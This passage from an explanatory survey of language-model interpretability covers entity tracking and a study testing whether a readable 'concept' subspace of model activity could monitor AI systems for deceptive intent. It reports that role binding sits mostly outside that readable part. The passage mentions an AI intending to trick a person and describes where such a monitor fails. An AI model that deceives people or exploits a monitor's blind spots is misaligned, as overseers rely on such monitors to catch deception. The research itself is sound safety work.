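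Models also seem to keep less of a running record than a symbolic program would. If objects move between boxes in a story, a program would update its record after every move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) concludes that the models it examined tend instead to gather the relevant sentences when asked about a particular box.

The clearest negative result comes from *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, November 2026). Earlier that year, Gurnee and colleagues had identified a small part of a language model's activity from which researchers can read, in ordinary words, the concepts the model is currently using. Some hoped to monitor AI systems this way. But an AI's intention to trick a person involves the same concepts as a person's intention to trick the AI, so such a monitor must also detect who fills which role. *A Bag of Concepts?* tested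 whether this part of the activity contains that information in three models with 12 or 27 billion weights.

A linear probe could tell almost perfectly from a model's full activity whether someone was the agent or the patient, but it did worse on the readable part alone than on a random part of the same size. Pushing the activity along a "role" direction in the readable part changed two of the models' outputs about roles, but affected the binding itself no more than comparable random pushes did. Removing the readable part specifically damaged binding in only one model. The models represented who was doing what to whom, but mostly in activity that this method does not translate into words.
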